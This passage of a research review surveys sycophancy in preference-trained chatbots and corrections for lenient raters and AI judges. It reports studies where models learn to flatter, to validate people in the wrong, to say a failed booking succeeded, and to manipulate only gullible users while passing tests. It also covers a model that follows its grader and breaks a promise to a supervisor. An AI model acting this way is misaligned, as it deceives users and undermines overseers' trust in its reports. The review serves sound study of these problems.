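No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was always one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped a reply win. The workers leaned towards agreement without ignoring accuracy. Their choices do not show why, because workers who wrote their own prompts may have believed the mistakes in them.

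In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare two replies to someone else's misconception. One reply corrected it with an explanation, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Since agreeing with the misconception didn't flatter the workers, their mistakes probably came from not knowing the answer.

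It is also unclear how much of the habit the trained models learned. Some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating users' mistakes, increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, an Anthropic model. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had contributed. When the researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

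### When agreement is the right answer

A preference for agreement does no harm if the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases. They had an AI grader judge both the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it, in three collections of human choices. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more than its rival, minus the share in which it agreed less:

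| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. Website visitors strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred replies that agreed less. That project set out to study diverse values, and its annotators may have acted more as judges than as customers.

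The three datasets differ more than we would expect if a taste for agreement were a fixed human trait, so the way a company collects feedback seems to matter a good deal. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, though, because the people, prompts and replies also differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so they cannot say how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

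### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

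The weight a developer gives to user ratings can determine whether a model learns to flatter, even if users' preferences stay the same. Suppose a frank reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main training signal, but loses by 2 points on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the frank reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

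OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. The case is therefore good evidence that a model trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings became sycophantic, but weaker evidence that those ratings were the main cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs up shows that a user liked a reply at the time, but not whether they later regretted following it.

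Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Some of a chatbot's agreement with users may come from information it is given about them rather than from its training. OpenAI noticed that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, without any further training.

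### Learning which users to please

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested in simulation what a model learns when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are its main source of reward, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down to the best and worst of them, and training made the approved replies more likely.

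Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and approved of replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users tended to react badly when it told them about the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

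The misleading feedback had a different cause in each setting. The therapy users had a habit of rewarding validation. The booking users could not see that the tool had failed, so they reasonably gave a thumbs up to a booking that seemed successful. Stricter users would have made the same mistake, and the remedy would have been to show them the result.

Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or dependent, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Such a small group can have this effect because the model can answer each kind of user differently, so feedback from the other 98% doesn't cancel out theirs. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model.

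The researchers attribute the manipulation to imperfect feedback rather than their optimisation method. Preliminary runs with another method gave similar results, as did training larger models from a different family. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiments show what a model would learn from such people without measuring how common they are. Paid raters are also harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

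### Lowering the bar for everyone

A chatbot often cannot tell which of its users want validation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what a chatbot learns under this uncertainty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversations with users played by another language model. The reward was the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, including the 24.6% found in RLVER, the training environment they had borrowed.

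The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A model's reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

The model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters before training and 34% to 36% after training without validation-seekers. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the figure by 3.1 points according to one AI judge and 4.4 according to another. Runs with the same mix of users could differ a lot. Endorsement of posters who asked for honesty rose by 11 points in one run with 50% validation-seekers and by 21 in another.

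Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to find out whether the model had lost its ability to recognise fault or had only become readier to endorse. The theory uses two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A high d′ means the model endorses blameless posters much more often than at-fault ones. A low c means it endorses posters readily, whether or not they are at fault.

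The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, for a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46, according to the first judge. With d′ unchanged, that drop would raise endorsement to about 77% of blameless posters and 52% of at-fault ones. In the experiment, d′ held steady or rose slightly, so the model could still distinguish the two groups but endorsed both more readily.

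Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose 11.1 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong, and 12.7 points when they made no request.

In further tests, the mix of users mattered more than whether the reward was for emotion. The researchers replaced the emotional reward with a rating of the whole conversation by an AI that did not know the user's private goal. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13.1 points when the share of validation-seekers went from zero to 50%, compared with 17.4 points under the emotional reward. Without validation-seekers, neither reward raised endorsement.

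When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It endorsed at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with at-fault posters who stated other goals. Users' preference for validation was the same when the goals were hidden, but hiding them led the model to extend this leniency to users with other goals.

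All of these users were simulated, and nobody has measured how many real users would reward validation, or how strongly. The main experiments also used a single small model. In a partial repeat with a Llama model, endorsement rose by 6 points in one run without any validation-seekers, so the mix of users does not explain every increase. Five of six publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. But those models differ from their originals in many other ways, and what the researchers predicted in advance about two of them held for only one.

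### Does warmth itself make models less reliable?

People often welcome a warm reply, so raters could push a model towards warmth without wanting it to agree with anything false. Researchers disagree about whether this would make the model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a language model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked them questions on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

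The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To check that training in general had not caused this, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The researchers concluded that warmth caused the additional errors, though the title of the journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), includes a more cautious "can".

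Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that, to separate the effect of warmth from that of retraining, researchers must compare warm models with models trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They trained three models on about 16,000 conversations of the type Ibrahim and colleagues had used, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The original replies also made the models worse on many tests. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

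Their scores on the four sources of questions that both teams used show how little the warm style added. Each figure here is the warm model's score minus the score of the model trained on unaltered replies, in percentage points:

| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −4 | −4 | +9 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
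| MASK (honesty under pressure) | +8 | +2 | +15 |

The two teams used different controls for warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on cold replies, which may have helped those models by making them more direct. Shi and colleagues used untouched replies as their control, but tested only models with about 8 billion parameters and trained them on roughly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any retraining, and in the 2025 study the smallest model was the only one to get worse at a standard test of broad knowledge. Neither paper reports large models trained on untouched replies, which would be the fairest comparison.

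Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does harm performance. Even with training data that matched the tests, the warm style lowered all three models' honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. A style adapted to each task did less damage, and improved one model by 20 points. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, also reduced its general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%, so mismatched training data cannot explain that drop. The same instruction raised Llama's mathematics score, however, so the effect depends on the model and the task.

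Shi and colleagues' paper also provides little evidence on whether warm training increases sycophancy. The three original models already gave the sycophantic answer 94% to 96% of the time on its test, so warm training could not have raised the rate much.

Both papers' main experiments trained models to imitate rewritten text, so no rater's approval was involved, but they are relevant to what would happen if raters rewarded warmth. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for improving users' moods did not make it endorse more posters who were at fault unless some users wanted validation.

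### When a model learns what its grader rewards

An automated grader can also favour approval if its instructions encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for 20 admirable-sounding values. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. A small Llama model trained under such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% under instructions that favoured the opposite values. No person rated the replies, so the gap came from the instructions, and it grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

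A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They took versions saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of a version on invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

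Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents' description of the grader made a difference of 16 points early in the run and 78 points late in it. The researchers saw the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 coding tests. The late version followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early one did, whether the documents set them against the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership, or European law. The two versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, so the late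 version had not simply become more suggestible.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the change to optimisation, since following the grader earns reward in almost any task. The change doesn't require a lenient grader, but it could make one more harmful. Suppose raters forgive mistakes when a model apologises. Ordinary training strengthens apologies if the model happens to produce them and they score well. A model that infers what raters reward could start apologising in situations its training never covered. It might not even need to be trained with lenient raters, because in the experiment documents about the grader were enough to change behaviour.

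The same model could behave well under a strict grader, so a test with careful raters might not reveal the problem. This is an inference from the experiment, which covered one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, and nobody has repeated the test with documents about lenient human raters.

### Kindness to the user and kindness to the model

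None of these cases separates sympathy for the model from other reasons for approval. The preference datasets, Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions and ChatGPT's thumbs ratings all include real people's judgments. Where these people leaned towards approval, they favoured replies that agreed with or pleased a user. Someone who rewards a chatbot for taking their side is responding to its kindness towards them rather than being kind to it. Some users may also have given a struggling chatbot a thumbs up because they felt sorry for it, but the data doesn't record the reason for a thumbs up.

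## Corrections for preference-based fine-tuning and how well they work

Developers can limit some effects of raters' kindness without knowing whether the kindness was meant for the user or the model. They can change how they collect judgments, adjust the data, change the training or replace the raters. The remedies for interactive agents help little here. Short-sighted learning and continuing tasks stop an agent from collecting praise in a loop, which cannot happen when each reply is the final step. COACH and regret models address the standard people judge by rather than their kindness, and Stochastic TAMER needs a task reward, which chatbots rarely have.

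### Changing how people judge

The simplest change is to ask trainers to compare two replies instead of scoring each one. This cancels out generosity that applies to both replies, but not a preference for apologies when only one reply apologises. It also loses information about how much better the chosen reply was.

Developers can also try to get people to judge in the way the training algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared short clips of a vehicle's route. The researchers tried to get them to choose by either total reward or regret, the standards that different algorithms assume.

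In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Seeing either measure brought people's choices closer to the assumption that they choose by that measure (p < 0.01). This shows that people can be influenced, but the method is no use in practice, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would not need raters.

The researchers then taught ten people to work out the total reward for themselves and another ten to work out the regret. Both lessons changed choices in the intended direction (p < 0.01). When people learned the method in one game and judged clips from another, the lesson on total reward still worked, but the lesson on regret made no clear difference. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the lesson had tired them out.

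Rewording the question took the least effort and had the smallest effect. With nine people in each group, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards total reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no clear shift towards regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two new questions clearly had its intended effect, and one shifted choices towards an assumption it was not meant to favour.

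These experiments used small groups and a game with known scores, and none tried to make people less lenient. They support trying new instructions on raters, but a developer would have to measure the result, since a reasonable-sounding question can shift people's ratings in the wrong direction. A developer could ask raters which reply has fewer errors and ask about tone separately. In the kitchen-robot experiments, trainers who could encourage the robot through a separate channel gave more balanced feedback on its work, which offers some support for this approach.

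Raters' beliefs about the purpose of their work may also matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments when they thought their answers would shape a learning system.

Another proposal is to hide the tone of replies from raters. A language model could rewrite every reply in the same neutral style, without apologies or displays of distress. Raters would score the neutral versions, and the developer would attach those scores to the originals. A wrong answer would then get the same score whether or not the model had sounded ashamed of it.

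Rewriting replies to remove emotional language before raters see them would work for single scores as well as comparisons, but it could also remove something useful, such as a justified expression of doubt. Raters also could not judge whether a reply to a grieving person was kind enough. If displays of distress matter morally, someone other than the raters would have to watch for them.

### Estimating each rater's leniency

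A developer who uses single scores can try to measure each rater's leniency and subtract it. Suppose two raters score replies from 1 to 7, including some test replies that deserve a 4. Rater A gives the test replies 5.5 on average and rater B gives them 4.5, so A is too generous by 1.5 points and B by 0.5. If A then gives one new reply a 6 and B gives another a 5.5, the corrected scores are 4.5 and 5, which puts B's reply ahead.

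The method fails if the developer has no known answers and both raters are generous. Their average score for the test replies is 5, so A looks half a point lenient and B half a point strict. Subtracting these differences gives both raters an average of 5, which is still a point too high. The same error occurs if the people who set the "known" answers were a point too generous themselves. Statistical models of rater strictness, such as those Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend, can separate strict raters from lenient ones, but without an outside standard they cannot detect leniency that all the raters share.

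Ordinary test items may also miss leniency towards one kind of reply. If the test replies are all plainly worded answers to sums, a rater who is lenient only towards apologetic replies will look accurate. A better set would contain the same wrong answers with and without an apology. The developer would also have to repeat the test, because a rater's leniency may change during a day of distressing work, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect.

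Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested a correction for individual raters on real data, scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to chatbot replies. For each person, the method fits:

person's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

The offset shows how high the person tends to score, and the slope shows how far apart they place good and bad replies. Estimates from only a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average for all raters. The weight it keeps on the person's own estimate is:

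weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much raters really differ, and V measures the uncertainty in the estimate for this rater. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average.

When Raj used the method to predict scores left out of the fitting, the typical error was 23.3 points, 8.58% lower than the 25.5 points when every rater had the same slope and offset. The method did not change which of two replies the system ranked higher, because multiplying by a positive slope and adding an offset leaves the order unchanged.

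The correction also cannot detect a habit that all the raters share. Raj compared people's scores with those of a reward model trained on preferences from largely the same group. If everyone in the group favours warm replies, the reward model will favour them too, and no individual's scores will stand out.

### Correcting a known preference during training

Some corrections target a preference for one feature. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extended DPO by giving each rater a bias towards a feature that the developer names in advance:

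P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)))

Each δ is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is rater k's bias. When only one reply has the feature, choices that the bias could explain have less effect on training. Suppose two replies are tied so far, so ordinary DPO gives the comparison a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 if a rater with a bias of 1 picks the reply with the feature, and rises to 0.73 if that rater picks the other reply.

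Shared habits cause the same difficulty here as they did with single scores. Suppose a warm reply and a plain one are otherwise equally good, and one rater picks the warm reply 73% of the time and another 60%. Two explanations predict exactly these choices. Warmth may add nothing to quality, and the raters may have biases of 1 and 0.4 points towards it. Or warmth may really be worth 0.4 points, and their biases may be 0.6 and 0.

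Ferrara and colleagues prove that the choices show only how much raters' biases differ, so a developer has to decide how much the trained model should favour the feature. By default, their method leaves the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, but the developer can instead set a target, such as having it appear in half of all replies.

The first test of the method used 60 simulated raters with known biases and replies signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. With ordinary DPO, the share of replies with the favoured kind of signature rose from a balanced start to 96%. The new method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. The second test used 30,847 judgments from 227 real people. Ordinary DPO made the model's replies longer, and the new method removed about half of that increase with no loss in judged quality.

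This is the strongest evidence that a developer can reduce a preference that real raters share without collecting new judgments. The experiments covered length, formatting and names, but not warmth or distress. The method would suit displays of distress if a program could label them reliably. However, a developer has to think of a feature before correcting for it. In the test with two biases, correcting one left the other in the model. The default setting also suppresses preferences that raters hold for good reasons. If longer answers are more helpful, the model will not learn to write them as often as it should.

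#### Unequal weights for thumbs up and down

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can learn from separate thumbs up and thumbs down, whereas DPO needs pairs of replies. KTO makes replies labelled good more likely than they were in the starting model and replies labelled bad less likely, and developers can give the two labels different weights. They usually do this because one label is much more common than the other, but the weights could also offset general leniency.

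Suppose users give a thumbs up to 90% of good replies and 50% of bad ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Every 1,000 ratings will then include 700 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down. In a simplified count where each thumbs up is worth +1 and each thumbs down −1, good replies average +0.8 and bad ones 0. If each thumbs down counts 2.33 times as much, which balances the totals, good replies average +0.67 and bad ones −0.67, so training would push the model away from bad replies.

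The weights do not help if users are lenient towards only some bad replies. If users approve 80% of the wrong answers that come with an apology, those answers still average +0.33. A large enough weight on thumbs down would make that average negative, but it would also penalise good replies that a few users disliked.

#### Penalties for emotional mirroring

A developer can also subtract points for a style that raters overvalue. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, argue that adult raters reward chatbots for validating feelings, while young people need some friction to learn to manage their emotions. They propose this reward:

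reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

Similarity measures how closely the emotion in the reply matches the emotion in the user's message. The penalty applies only above the threshold τ, so the model gains nothing by becoming cold or hostile. At the suggested values of 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ, a reply with a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.05 points, and a perfect match loses only 0.07. If raters' fondness for mirroring added half a point to a reply's score, as in the hypothetical bonus for distress, most of that half point would remain. λ would have to be about 0.7 to cancel it.

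The formula also misses some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A chatbot could agree with a user's false belief in a neutral tone, or display its own distress to a cheerful user, without losing points. But it would lose points for sharing someone's happiness about good news.

Jiao and colleagues also propose that the chatbot switch to a more detached style when a classifier detects strong emotion. They acknowledge that it might then respond insensitively to someone in serious distress, and that the ideal of detachment reflects Western traditions. They outline a plan for testing their proposals with experts, simulated users and then adolescents, but report no experiment.

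### Replacing raters with AI judges

Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, uses an AI model to choose between replies according to written principles. This AI judge has no reason to soften its criticism out of politeness, and it can judge millions of replies. But the people who write the principles can still pass on their own habits. Jiao and colleagues argue that a principle asking for the reply a courteous and amiable person would give encourages a model to avoid disagreement. They prefer principles that reward distinguishing feelings from facts and helping people solve problems themselves.

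AI judges follow changes in their instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and almost all the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". A developer can therefore make a judge stricter by rewriting its rubric, which is much easier than changing a human habit. But a carelessly generous rubric will make the judge more lenient on every reply.

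#### Judges that accept wrong answers

AI judges can also be lenient without being asked. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had marked much of this feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, the judges still had high overall accuracy.

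This kind of leniency hides differences between models. If a judge accepts 96% of valid replies and 75% of invalid ones, the share it accepts is:

share accepted = 0.96 × θ + 0.75 × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of valid replies. A model whose replies are valid 90% of the time scores 93.9%, and one whose replies are valid 70% of the time scores 89.7%, so a true gap of 20 points appears as a gap of about four.

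Using more judges did not solve the problem, because most of them tended to accept invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19.2% of it. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any item that at least four judges called invalid. With this rule, the largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

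Using human labels to correct for the judge's errors worked better still. If people label a sample of replies, a developer can measure how often the judge accepts valid and invalid ones, then use those rates to calculate θ. For the weaker model in the example, (0.897 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) gives the correct answer of 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind. Jain and colleagues used a related method, with human labels for five models' feedback, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. Labelling the feedback of the five models they added to an existing dataset took about 200 hours of human work.

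This correction works well for comparing finished models but less well for training. It estimates how many replies the judge wrongly accepted, but not which ones, so a model trained on the judge's verdicts would still be rewarded for those replies. It also assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every model, which may not be true if one model is better at sounding successful.

#### Newer judges

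More recent studies suggest this last concern is justified. *OSReward* (2026) examines AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a computer task. Most judges tended to be lenient, and their most common error was accepting an unfinished task. They relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they often missed failures when the agent claimed to have succeeded. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2, was strict and rejected more of the successful attempts.

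How strict an LLM judge is depends on the task, the model and the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 combinations of design choices on a test of classifying answers, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On one group of items, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. A long, detailed prompt lowered the measured rate of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while changing how much the models reasoned made no difference. The choice of model mattered most, and two judges that differed only in their model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items.

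Direct comparisons of AI judges with human evaluators give mixed results. According to *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), AI judges gave higher scores than human evaluators in several clinical studies, though nobody had tested whether the rubrics were responsible. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), an AI judge scored legal reports slightly lower overall than people did (by 0.05), even though the same model had written the reports. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that AI judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned the consequences of their verdicts.

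Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine AI models on a scale built from human judgments of hateful comments and found that the models' strictness differed from people's. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to call a comment hateful only on stronger evidence. High agreement was again a poor guide to quality, since the models largely agreed about whether comments called for violence but did not use the steps of the answer scale in a consistent order.

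AI judges are therefore often too lenient themselves, but it is not clear whether they inherit this from human raters. A judge may have learned from preference data to approve too readily, or it may fail to notice errors. The second explanation fits the computer-use results well, since those judges trust the agent's report too much. Either way, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge still needs reliable human labels to check it.

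### Would expert raters be less lenient?

Experts should be better at spotting the persuasive falsehoods that Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes preferred because they could not check them. But experts may still judge by different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

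The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Reliability on the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Individual psychiatrists' average scores across all scales ranged from 3.64 to 4.19. They disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts.

The psychiatrists' scores differed most on how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI. On this scale, the most generous psychiatrist averaged 3.8, while the strictest averaged 2.1 and gave 92% of the replies a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The generous one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

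Subtracting each rater's leniency would be a mistake in this case, because it would treat the 1.7-point gap as one person's generosity when the two psychiatrists disagreed about what a safe reply should contain. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers keep the experts' different views separate instead of averaging them, and ask each expert to state their approach before they start rating. Somebody still has to decide which approach a chatbot should follow.

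The study included no non-experts and did not measure sympathy, so it cannot show whether psychiatrists are more or less lenient than ordinary raters. Its sample of three psychiatrists is also too small to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. It does show that professional training and a shared rubric are not enough to make raters' scores interchangeable.

### Tested and proposed corrections

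None of the tests in this table measured sympathy for a language model.

| Status | Correction | Habit it addresses | Result or reason for it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with people | Comparisons in place of scores | Equal generosity to all replies | Cancels generosity given to both replies | Keeps any bonus for one reply; loses the size of differences |
| Tested with people | Teaching raters or rewording the question | Judging differently from how the algorithm assumes | Teaching often worked; rewording had small, uneven effects (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Fatigue; tested on game routes |
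| Tested on people's ratings | A slope and offset for each rater | Differences in strictness | 8.58% less error (Raj) | Misses shared habits |
| Tested on people's choices | A bias term for a named feature | Shared preference for that feature | Removed about half of the lengthening (Ferrara and colleagues) | Developer must name the feature and decide how common it should be |
| Tested on AI judges | Correction using human labels | Accepting wrong answers | Largest error fell to 1.2 points (Jain and colleagues) | Human labelling; does not identify the errors |
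| Proposed | Hiding tone from raters | Sympathy, liking for warmth | Raters could not reward what they did not see | May remove useful content |
| Proposed | Test replies with and without an apology | Leniency towards apologetic replies | Would measure the effect directly | Needs trustworthy known answers |
| Proposed | Extra weight on thumbs down | General reluctance to criticise | Would offset an excess of approval | Misses leniency towards one kind of reply |
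| Proposed | Penalty for emotional mirroring | Liking for validation | Would lower the reward for matching a user's mood (Jiao and colleagues) | May make replies insensitive; suggested penalty is small |
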